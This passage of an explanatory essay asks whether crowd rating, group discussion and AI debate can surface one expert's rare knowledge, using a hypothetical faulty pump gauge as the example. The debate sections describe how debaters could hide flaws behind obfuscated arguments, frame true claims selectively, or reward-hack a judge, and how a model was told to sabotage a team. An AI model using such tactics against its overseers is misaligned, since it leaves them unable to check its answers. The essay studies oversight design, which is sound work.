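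Stewart and colleagues found that X had displayed no notes in 42 of the 48 languages that had fewer than 100 notes each. The small number of notes may partly explain this. If a language has ten notes and each has an 8% chance of appearing, there is a 43% chance that none will, and 34 of the languages in the study had ten notes or fewer.

People who can't read Greek mostly leave Greek notes alone, so those notes lack raters but get few uninformed votes against them. People who know nothing about the pump operator's gauge, however, can still read her note about it and may think they can judge it. Recruiting more Greek speakers, as Andreou and Sirivianos recommend, should help Greek notes, while recruiting more of the general public would mostly add votes against the operator's note. An option for raters to say they can't tell would help her more, if people used it.

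### Accurate notes that never appear

The notes that X displays seem to be reliable, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024) found 97% of the notes they examined on this topic entirely accurate, according to Miller and colleagues. Stewart and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that notes with helpful status tend to be accurate.

But this describes only the notes that passed. If X displayed one accurate note and withheld 99 others, every displayed note would be accurate. Stewart and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to get enough agreement. The two figures cover different topics and samples, so they can't be combined, but a system can easily display mostly accurate notes and still withhold most of the accurate notes it receives.

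Truong and colleagues estimated how many good notes the algorithm withholds by running a simulation, where they could set each note's true helpfulness in advance. They ran X's code on 20,000 artificial notes and 10,750 artificial raters, with about 1.8 million ratings spread as unevenly as real ones. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in every set-up they tried. The share exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency, and also rose when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side.

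Most of these failures seem to come from missing ratings. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes and nobody was strongly polarised, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. This is encouraging for bridging as a principle, although no real system could ask everyone to rate everything.

The simulations don't model the problem at the pumping station, because each artificial rater responds to how helpful a note really is, even though leniency and bias also affect the ratings. More ratings would not help if most raters could not recognise a correct note. Some of the simulated results also look too pessimistic compared with the real data. When the artificial notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. Allen and colleagues found nothing like that among vaccine notes, though an accurate note can still fail the simulation's test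 of helpfulness.

### The influence of very active raters

Community Notes gives no extra weight to contributors who know about a subject, but those who rate many notes have more influence. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) studied about 184 million ratings from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings. On posts by accounts the researchers could link to a US party, the most active tenth of raters were also more sharply divided along party lines than less active raters.

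When Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, lost their helpful status. That is a lot of influence for ten people among about 1.3 million. It doesn't show that the ten were wrong or biased, since removing so many ratings would also affect notes that were only just above the threshold. The researchers also kept everyone else's ratings the same, although other contributors might have rated more notes if the busiest ones had left.

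When knowledge is rare, the most active raters may not be the people who have it. Someone who rates thousands of notes on many subjects will have seen little of most of the places involved, and the pump operator may care about only one note a year. Nudo and colleagues suggest studying limits on how much any one person can contribute. Such limits would make the result depend less on a few enthusiasts, but the operator would still have only one vote.

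### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began to let AI programs propose notes, though human ratings still decide which notes appear. Over the next seven months, these programs wrote 7.4% of all notes, and Purnell reports that X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes.

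AI notes don't always do better than human ones. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), X displayed 13.1% of an AI writer's notes and 18.0% of the human notes in the comparison. But raters gave a "not helpful" verdict to 1.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The AI's notes were submitted later and so had less time to collect ratings, which may explain part of their lower display rate.

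The Community Writer is designed to favour notes that many people will approve of. It produces several drafts and uses a model trained on past ratings to choose the best. Other filters reject drafts that seem unlikely to reach helpful status. After submission, the program deletes notes with poor early ratings. X gives all AI writers a similar incentive. It allows a writer 50 notes a day if its helpful notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of the total, and up to 500 a day if the figure is 20%.

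This saves volunteers a lot of work. The Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the displayed notes. But an AI that had somehow learned about the faulty gauge would have good reason to discard the note before anyone saw it, because most raters would not recognise it as correct.

People still contribute notes that AI does not. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues describe the human-only notes as beyond the scope of AI writing. Some of these notes may draw on local knowledge, but others may concern posts that never reached the AI writers or for which a filter rejected a good AI draft. Comparing the sources that people and AI cite on these posts would help show which explanation applies.

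### The case for bridging

Bridging was designed for political conflict, where it has advantages. A camp can't publish a note by sending more raters, since their ratings mostly move the note's position and add little to its helpfulness. The rule also works without anyone deciding who is an expert. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's creators recall that many people "did not want a tech or media company deciding" what was misleading. Professional fact-checkers have met the same distrust. When Meta ended its partnership with them in the United States in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called them too politically biased. Whether or not he was right, a correction does little good among readers who reject its source.

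Bertani and colleagues studied 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the 2022 change from majority voting to bridging. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, with a measure of that division falling from 0.74 to 0.65. The division also weakened among people who were active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that new contributors earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the eventual verdict, and finding an obvious flaw takes less effort than checking that a note's sources support it.

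The evidence that the notes got better is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). X was also changing in other ways during those months, so the study doesn't show that the new rule alone caused the fall in polarisation.

Andreou and Sirivianos describe an alternative by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), who argue that consensus rules push minority raters towards the majority's view. They would instead weight raters by demonstrated reliability, which could help a specialist who is usually right when others are wrong. Like log-odds weights, however, this method requires answers that people accept as correct. On a contested election claim, choosing those answers would bring back the dispute over who decides. At the pumping station, a second gauge could supply the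 answer. A developer could therefore use bridging for political disputes and an inspection for claims like the operator's.

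## Whether group discussion brings out what one member knows

An inspection can settle the operator's claim only if somebody takes it seriously enough to order one. Letting the raters talk might be the simplest way to make that happen. One of the operators could tell the other 198 about the gauge, and the vote might change. But psychologists have studied such discussions since the 1980s and found that groups often fail to use what only one member knows.

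### The hidden-profile experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight facts in his favour and four against. B and C each had four in favour and four against. The remaining facts about all three were neutral.

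In some groups, every member read all the facts. Before discussion, 67% of these students preferred A, and 83% of their groups chose him afterwards. In the other groups, each member read all four points against A but only two of the eight in his favour, and each person received a different two. The four members together still had A's whole profile, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose him.

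Discussion mostly confirmed what the members already thought. When the researchers had divided the facts to favour B, support for him rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Across the whole experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and 43 of them chose that candidate.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option becomes visible only when members combine what they know. Suppose that three members of a pump crew must choose between postponing the overhaul (Plan A) and checking the gauge first (Plan B), and that eleven equally important facts bear on the choice:

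| Who knows the facts | For Plan A | For Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | 4 | 1 |
| Only the first member | 0 | 2 |
| Only the second member | 0 | 2 |
| Only the third member | 0 | 2 |
| The crew as a whole | 4 | 7 |

Each of the three crew members knows four facts for Plan A and three for Plan B, so all three vote for Plan A, although their combined facts favor Plan B. Weighting the votes can't help, because nobody votes for Plan B. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point with an example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one.

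The two operators in a pool of 200 are better placed than this crew, because they already favour the right plan and only need to explain why.

### Why private facts have little influence

Part of the explanation is chance. If n people know a fact and each has an independent probability p of mentioning it, the probability that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 30%, a fact that all three crew members know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the crew will mention about 2.6 of the four facts for Plan A and 2.5 of the seven for Plan B, so the wrong plan comes out slightly ahead even though nobody is biased. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and argue for facts that support their existing preference, and all three crew members begin by preferring Plan A.

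Adding people makes the imbalance worse. In a group of twelve, a fact that everyone knows would come up 99% of the time, while a fact that only one person knows would still come up only 30% of the time. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises research consistent with this, in which larger groups talked for longer but spent a larger share of the discussion on shared facts.

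A fact that only one member knows also gets less credit when that member mentions it. The National Communication Association explains that other members can't confirm it and may respond without enthusiasm, so the person who raised it may not do so again. People who mention facts that everyone knows come across as more competent and have more influence, so a member who wants colleagues' respect might do better to talk about those.

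A group may choose the wrong option even after its members share everything they know. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information, then had them read a record of a discussion that included every fact. Most still missed the right option, because they judged each fact by how well it fitted their first preference. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation that this tendency alone would make almost half of groups fail after a complete exchange.

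The original experiment left some doubt about whether A was the best candidate, since a third of the students who read everything preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed most of that doubt by assigning a rating to each characteristic and paying participants to find the best candidate. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had complete information. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how fully groups brought out their private facts, but only 0.25 with how much they concentrated their discussion on those facts. These correlations correspond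 to about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. Getting each private fact into the open therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it, although more capable groups might both share more and decide better for other reasons.

### When a group does as well as its best member

On some problems, one member with the right answer is enough for the group to get it right. *The more the merrier?* describes a problem as highly demonstrable if people who failed to solve it would still be likely to recognise a correct solution. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, put algebra problems near the high end of demonstrability and jury decisions near the low end, where a juror who is right may give way to the majority.

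Levine and Smith take their account of demonstrability from Laughlin and Ellis (1986). For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must agree on a system for finding it, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to apply that system. At least one member must know the answer and be able to show why it is right, and the others must be able to follow. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the strength of the argument, not the speaker's confidence, predicts whether the majority will change its mind.

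Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives an example from the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman squeezed some of the booster rockets' seal material in a clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. It stayed compressed, which showed the other investigators that the seals could not work properly in the cold. They did not need to trust Feynman's judgement, because they could see the result.

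A group can also succeed by knowing whom to believe. In its review of earlier research, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that human teams reliably match their best member when they know who that is. Otherwise they usually beat their average member but fall short of their best. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes pairs of people making perceptual judgements together. Pairs whose members had similar ability gained from working together, but when one member was much better, the pair did worse than that member alone.

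An operator who remembers the repair could hold a second gauge next to the first, as Feynman did. If she can say only that the plan feels wrong, she has nothing to show her colleagues, unlike the specialists who adjudicated the eye photographs. Her colleagues have no agreed method for checking her judgement, and they wouldn't recognise it as correct.

A group can therefore use tacit knowledge only by deferring to the person who has it, so it must first decide that she is the expert. She might earn that trust by predicting which part of a pump will be worn, but her colleagues can't check her prediction until the crew opens the pump, which may be too late for the plan they are discussing.

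### AI models that withhold facts from each other

AI developers also rely on discussion when they have several models confer before giving a joint answer. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four copies of a model choose whether to evacuate people to North Hill, West City or East Town. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. One copy knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town.

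Across the 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% with discussion, but people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%.

To find where the models were failing, Li and colleagues attached everything each model knew about the case to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Those starting accuracies were unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0% on the full set of tasks, but the improvement would be large even from 55.0%. The models could reason well with the facts once they had them. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's human readers, by contrast, were given every fact, and most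 still chose wrongly.

Forced disclosure worked because the information unique to each model was only a sentence or two in its instructions. An operator with twenty years at a station can't include everything she knows in her first message, and she may not realise which part of it matters.

### AI teams that compromise with their expert

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams in which one member had all the special knowledge. They had teams of four AI models rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and gave one model on each team the experts' reasoning about each item. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position.

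The teams' average error was 25.1 when nobody said which model was the expert and 25.4 when the researchers named it, while the expert working alone averaged about 15. Teams in which all four models had the expert information had an average error of 16.2, so discussion itself did not cause the higher error.

In one transcript, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in spacesuits that control temperature. A teammate agreed that the expert had raised valid points, then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. Teams that compromised like this more often fell further behind their expert. A similar compromise at the pumping station would be to postpone the overhaul by six months instead of a year. Everyone might accept that, and the pump might still break.

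The moon task used small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Pappu and colleagues used stronger models and reported that teams fell short by between 6.3% and 41.1%. These losses are relative to a perfect team that gives the right answer whenever any member has it, and they come from teams that did not know who the expert was. The full results look better for naming the expert:

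| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

When teams were told which member was the expert, they did better than the best single model on four of the five tests. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, naming the expert closed most of the gap to the perfect team. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams struggle mainly to use expertise, rather than to identify it. That fits the moon task, but on these tests identifying the expert seems to matter a good deal. A developer could not easily copy the method, because the researchers chose the expert for each problem by checking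 which models had answered it correctly.

Compromise also protected the teams when the researchers told one model to sabotage the ranking, and the results suffered very little. A team that adopted any named expert's answer without question would have no protection against someone who falsely claimed to know the station.

### Rules that route information

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tests a setup in which AI models don't choose what to mention. In one task, 16 clue cards together identify the right answer out of twelve, and no single card is enough. AI workers copy their cards into a shared table, a program checks each entry against the card, and another model answers from the table. The answer was right 26% of the time when three workers held two cards each, 96% when they held four each, and 100% when four workers covered all 16 cards. A small model using the full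 table scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times its size that reasoned about the same cards without a table.

The rules worked only under certain conditions. Han found that directing evidence according to members' credentials helped only when the credentials were accurate. In a simulation, penalties for false reports achieved nothing when nobody could check the reports. In three other tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from valid rules, apparently because it could work out the same result from the raw records.

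Better models may therefore make some of these rules unnecessary, but no model can use a card that nobody has passed on. Han's program also couldn't check an operator's feeling about a pump, because there is no original card to compare it with.

### Which remedies have evidence

Collecting judgements privately before a discussion gives the developer a record that the operator rejected Plan A before her colleagues changed her mind, but it does not improve the discussion. Stasser and Titus did this in every group, as did Pappu and colleagues. Announcing those judgements to the group can do harm. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that began with preferences.

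Telling members who knows what has better support. Nicholson and colleagues list it among the methods that improved both the exchange of facts and the final decision in human groups, along with making groups rank all the options. Changing a group's size or making it more accountable to outsiders improved neither. Longer discussion did not reliably help AI models. GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds of discussion to 13.3% after 20.

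Real disagreement usually helps. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) reports that groups did better when members disagreed before the discussion, and better still when one member favoured the right answer. But Stasser and Titus found no benefit from dividing a group between two wrong candidates.

Assigning someone to disagree has had mixed results. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member argue for a different option, which brought out more facts but did not improve decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. When Li and colleagues told one AI model in a group of four to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

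Asking everyone for doubts may work better. Li and colleagues had each model spend two rounds offering one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models improved to more than 70%. Nicholson and colleagues asked human groups in a hiring task to imagine that their decision had failed and to explain why. They report that this improved both the exchange of facts and the decisions. An operator who has to explain why the pump broke under Plan A may think of the gauge for the first time, and can mention it without seeming to attack her colleagues.

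But 200 raters can't hold one conversation. If the developer divides them into 40 groups of five, the two operators will be in two groups at most. Even if they persuade everyone in those groups, Plan B gets ten votes and Plan A gets 190. The developer would have to pass the operators' reason to the other 38 groups, where nobody could confirm it without a second gauge.

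## What debate can and cannot bring to a judge

In AI debate, if one of the two systems knows about the gauge, it can tell every judge who considers the plan. Whether a judge hears the operators' reason would then not depend on which discussion group the operators joined.

### The argument for debate

The case for debate rests on four premises:

1. When an answer has a serious flaw, at least one debater knows about it.
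2. That debater gains by revealing the flaw.
3. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a leaf question.
4. The judge answers the leaf question correctly.

If all four hold, the judge reaches the right verdict without having to understand the whole answer, and training on such verdicts rewards honest answers.

The premise about incentives looks the safest, because debate is a contest, but a debater who wants to win may have no reason to reveal everything. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI judge's instructions give the win to the critic, Bob, whenever Alice's final answer is incorrect, so Bob has a strong reason to look for an error. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters can lead the judge to the right verdict and still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. A debater who can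 defeat Plan A by showing that it breaks the pump's warranty doesn't need to mention the gauge. The judge would then be right about Plan A but wouldn't learn about the gauge, which next month's plan might also rely on.

### Who knows about the gauge

The other premises depend on who has the decisive knowledge and whether they can prove it.

Suppose the station's repair log records that a technician checked the gauge against an accurate one and found that it read too high. The debater who supports Plan B quotes the entry, and a program confirms that the quotation is genuine. A judge who knows nothing about pumps can now see that Plan A relies on a false reading. All four premises hold. Debate is also useful here because the judge might never have found that entry in thousands of pages of records.

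Now suppose nobody wrote the fault down, and the debater learned of it from a crew member who has since retired. The opponent replies that the crew replaced the gauge afterwards. Either operator could say immediately which statement is true, but both sound reasonable to a generalist judge, who can only guess. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit in their original proposal, writing that debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal, and that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

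Debaters also have less incentive to make a claim the judge can't check. If judges usually disbelieve such claims, a debater who mentions the gauge usually loses, and training teaches it to argue about something else. If judges usually believe them, training rewards debaters for inventing faulty gauges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* takes the strict approach and tells its judge to reject a mathematical solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. This is sensible in mathematics, where a debater might cite a theorem that doesn't exist, but an operator has no proof to offer for an unrecorded observation.

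Finally, suppose that only the two operators know about the fault, and that no record or conversation available to the debaters mentions it. Both debaters accept the reading, so they argue about something else, such as whether a healthy pump can safely run for another year. The judge may answer that question correctly and still approve the wrong plan.

| Premise | A log proves the fault | A debater knows, but only an operator could confirm it | Only the operators know |
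|---|---|---|---|
| A debater knows the flaw | Yes | Yes | No |
| The debater gains by revealing it | Yes | Only if the judge might believe it | There is nothing to reveal |
| The dispute narrows to the right question | Yes | Yes | No, both debaters accept the reading |
| The judge answers correctly | Yes | Only by asking an operator | Perhaps, but about something else |

Even a debater who knows nothing about the fault could object that nobody has checked the gauge recently. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. But they also warned that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing is certain, and almost every plan relies on something unchecked. The judge would have to weigh each check against the harm it might prevent, and the one-day inspection of the gauge would probably be worth doing.

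### Checking a long argument with a few questions

Irving and colleagues used a count of prime numbers to show how debaters can narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice also states how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these smaller counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime.

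Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. One of their main tools is cross-examination, which replaces the repeated splitting with a single objection:

1. Alice writes down every step of her calculation and the result of each step.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs.
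3. The judge reads which step Bob named, the result Alice gave for it and its two inputs.
4. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

In their model, each result is a single bit, a zero or a one. Naming one step out of s takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. That is about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps and 43 for one with a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that when the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them and the debaters' messages combined. For a million input bits, no debate can therefore get by with fewer than about 20.

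These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. One of the paper's open questions is whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

Twenty of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look. The other three require no expertise, because the judge only has to compare one step with its inputs. But the state of the gauge is part of the input, the facts from which the calculation starts, rather than a step in the calculation. In the model, both debaters see the whole input and the judge can read any part of it correctly, but at the pumping station, a generalist judge can't read the fact that matters, and the debaters may not have it either.

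### Sending the leaf question to the operator

A developer could let generalists follow the debate and have the operator answer only the leaf question. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to assess a maintenance plan and two minutes to answer a question about one instrument. Assessing 100 plans would take her 50 hours. Answering one leaf question from each would take three hours and 20 minutes, or 20 minutes if only ten of the questions concern her station.

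The leaf question also helps the developer find her. "Has the crew replaced the gauge since the repair?" makes it fairly obvious whom to call, whereas a plan to postpone an overhaul doesn't show that it needs someone who knows about a particular gauge. If a debater knows about the fault but can't prove it, helping to find that person may be the most useful thing debate can contribute. The judge only has to recognise that somebody else can settle the question, not decide whom to believe.

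Letting one answer decide the outcome has drawbacks. If the operator gets 5% of such questions wrong, at least 5% of the verdicts that depend on her answer will be wrong. Asking both operators separately would help catch careless mistakes, but not wrong answers that both give because they want the overtime.

Tacit knowledge may also be lost as the debaters narrow their dispute. A yes-or-no question about the gauge leaves out the clues an operator would notice beside the pump, and the debaters may be unable to put her unease into a leaf question.

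Developers would also have to keep asking the operator. Irving and colleagues suggested saving human time by training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. But a model trained on generalists' verdicts will predict that the gauge is fine, and one trained on the operator's verdicts will go out of date when the crew replaces the gauge.

### Judges who are sometimes wrong

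In May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a form of debate for judges who are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions the judge could face. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every such replacement.

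This protects claims with several independent supports. Suppose Alice argues that the pump is badly worn because the oil contains metal, the motor draws more current than it used to, and the gauge reads high. If each reason is enough alone and Bob can mark the questions behind only one of them, Alice still wins with the others.

If the gauge is Alice's only evidence, Bob marks the question about the gauge and answers it himself. Alice then loses even if she is right and the judge is an operator who would have said so. Bob has to mark only that one question, so a tiny allowance ε is enough. If the judge could face 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark 100 of them.

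A commenter on the proposal made a similar objection. If the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, Bob could rewrite every answer relevant to that program, because the relevant questions are a tiny share of all possible questions about programs.

Alice would also lose under this rule if she defended Plan A, because Plan A depends on the gauge too and Bob would mark the same question. A developer who held both debates would learn that any case for either plan would fail if there were a mistake about the gauge. The developer couldn't tell from the debates which plan is right, but would have a good reason to inspect the gauge.

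The value of ε also depends on which questions the developer counts. Suppose generalist judges are always wrong about local instruments and right about everything else. If local instruments make up 0.1% of the questions they ordinarily face, their error rate is 0.1%. But if debaters learn to steer disputes towards what judges can't check, half of the leaf questions about maintenance plans might concern local instruments, and the error rate on those leaf questions would be 50%. UK AISI acknowledges that the questions judges ordinarily face may be very different from the ones debates produce. The developer can observe which questions the debates produce, but still has to assume how often the judges are wrong about them.

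The discussion below the proposal gives two possible ways to set ε. The developer could compare the judges' answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time, or raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little. The second approach would only show how much error debate can tolerate, which may be less than the judges make.

### Claims that turn on one fact

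Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, assume that the judge answers the leaf question correctly and ask how easily one false claim can hide among many. Alice splits her main claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice splits that one too. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the leaf question, which is whether the last claim is true.

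Suppose the main claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the main claim is false, at most half of them really do, so Alice is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Those papers are among the two thirds that she counted in her favour. If Bob picks one of these at random, his chance of catching her is at least

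(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Eleven independent picks raise the chance to about 96%.

However, if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake overturns the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random finds that mistake only 2% of the time, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rules of this debate, he could instead object that the claim is too sensitive to a single mistake.

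Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. It is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers and 50 when she claims 50 of the 99. If her main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false smaller claim. Over d rounds of splitting, his chance of reaching a false leaf is at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of catching the error, so about 190 separate debates give a 95% chance. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking every claim at the lowest level would take 970,299 questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no debate of this kind can do substantially better if it can use only the judge's answers to questions, and not how the judge reaches them.

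A maintenance plan is usually more like the 50 papers. Suppose Plan A is sound only if 20 assumptions all hold, one of which is that the gauge is accurate. The plan's sensitivity is then 20. If the developer allows a maximum sensitivity of four, Alice loses whenever she defends such a plan, even when all 20 assumptions are true. If the developer allows 20, an assumption picked at random is the one about the gauge one time in 20.

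An opponent who knows about the gauge can make the search unnecessary. Suppose the debater who supports Plan B speaks first and claims that Plan A has a fault, namely that the gauge reads high. By Li and colleagues' definition, this claim has a sensitivity of only one, because it is false only if the gauge is accurate. One question to the operator settles it. A plan that depends on many facts is therefore hard to confirm but easy to refute if somebody knows which fact to check.

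Debaters often won't know where to look, even if they have all the information they need. A dishonest debater with limited computing power can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* describes a method that avoids this problem for arguments that are not too sensitive, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues' method covers the same arguments and works for each individual question.

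Random picking also helps when only the operators know about the fault. Bob can pick "the gauge is accurate" from the list of assumptions without suspecting a problem, and the operator can then say that it is false. The debaters can therefore expose a flaw they don't know about, provided they list what the plan depends on and somebody sends the question to the right person.

A list can easily leave out the assumption that matters, though. If Alice writes "the pressure is healthy" and cites the reading, a judge may not notice that this assumes an accurate gauge. If there are only 20 assumptions, the developer might also do better without a debate, because the operator could answer a question about each one in 40 minutes and then say whether the list is missing anything.

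### Experiments in which debaters hold the evidence

The best experimental results for debate come from cases where the debaters can prove what they know. Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit appeared in a handwritten image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels the programs revealed, and the programs could not fake them. The program arguing for the wrong digit had to commit to its answer at the start. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% without debate to 88.9% with it.

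Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with "consultancy", where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time.

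*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most people who use AI hear from one model rather than two. Consultancy is therefore closer to everyday use than debate is, but a real AI adviser would presumably be right more than half the time.

Debaters don't always use the evidence they hold. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and most came from a university debating team, so less practised debaters might miss more. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate was no better than consultancy.

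In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues again let the debaters read stories that the judges could not see, but this time the debaters were AI models. Human judges outperformed AI judges. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when Kenton and colleagues extended this work in 2024 to subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. In many of those tasks, the debaters had no hidden text to reveal.

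Debate may not be the best way for two AI consultants to help a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the consultants worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse. But if neither consultant knows about the gauge, they have no disagreement about it to resolve.

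### What happens without certified evidence

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debaters who had no special document to quote. They analysed 507 human judgements about scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read three short rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

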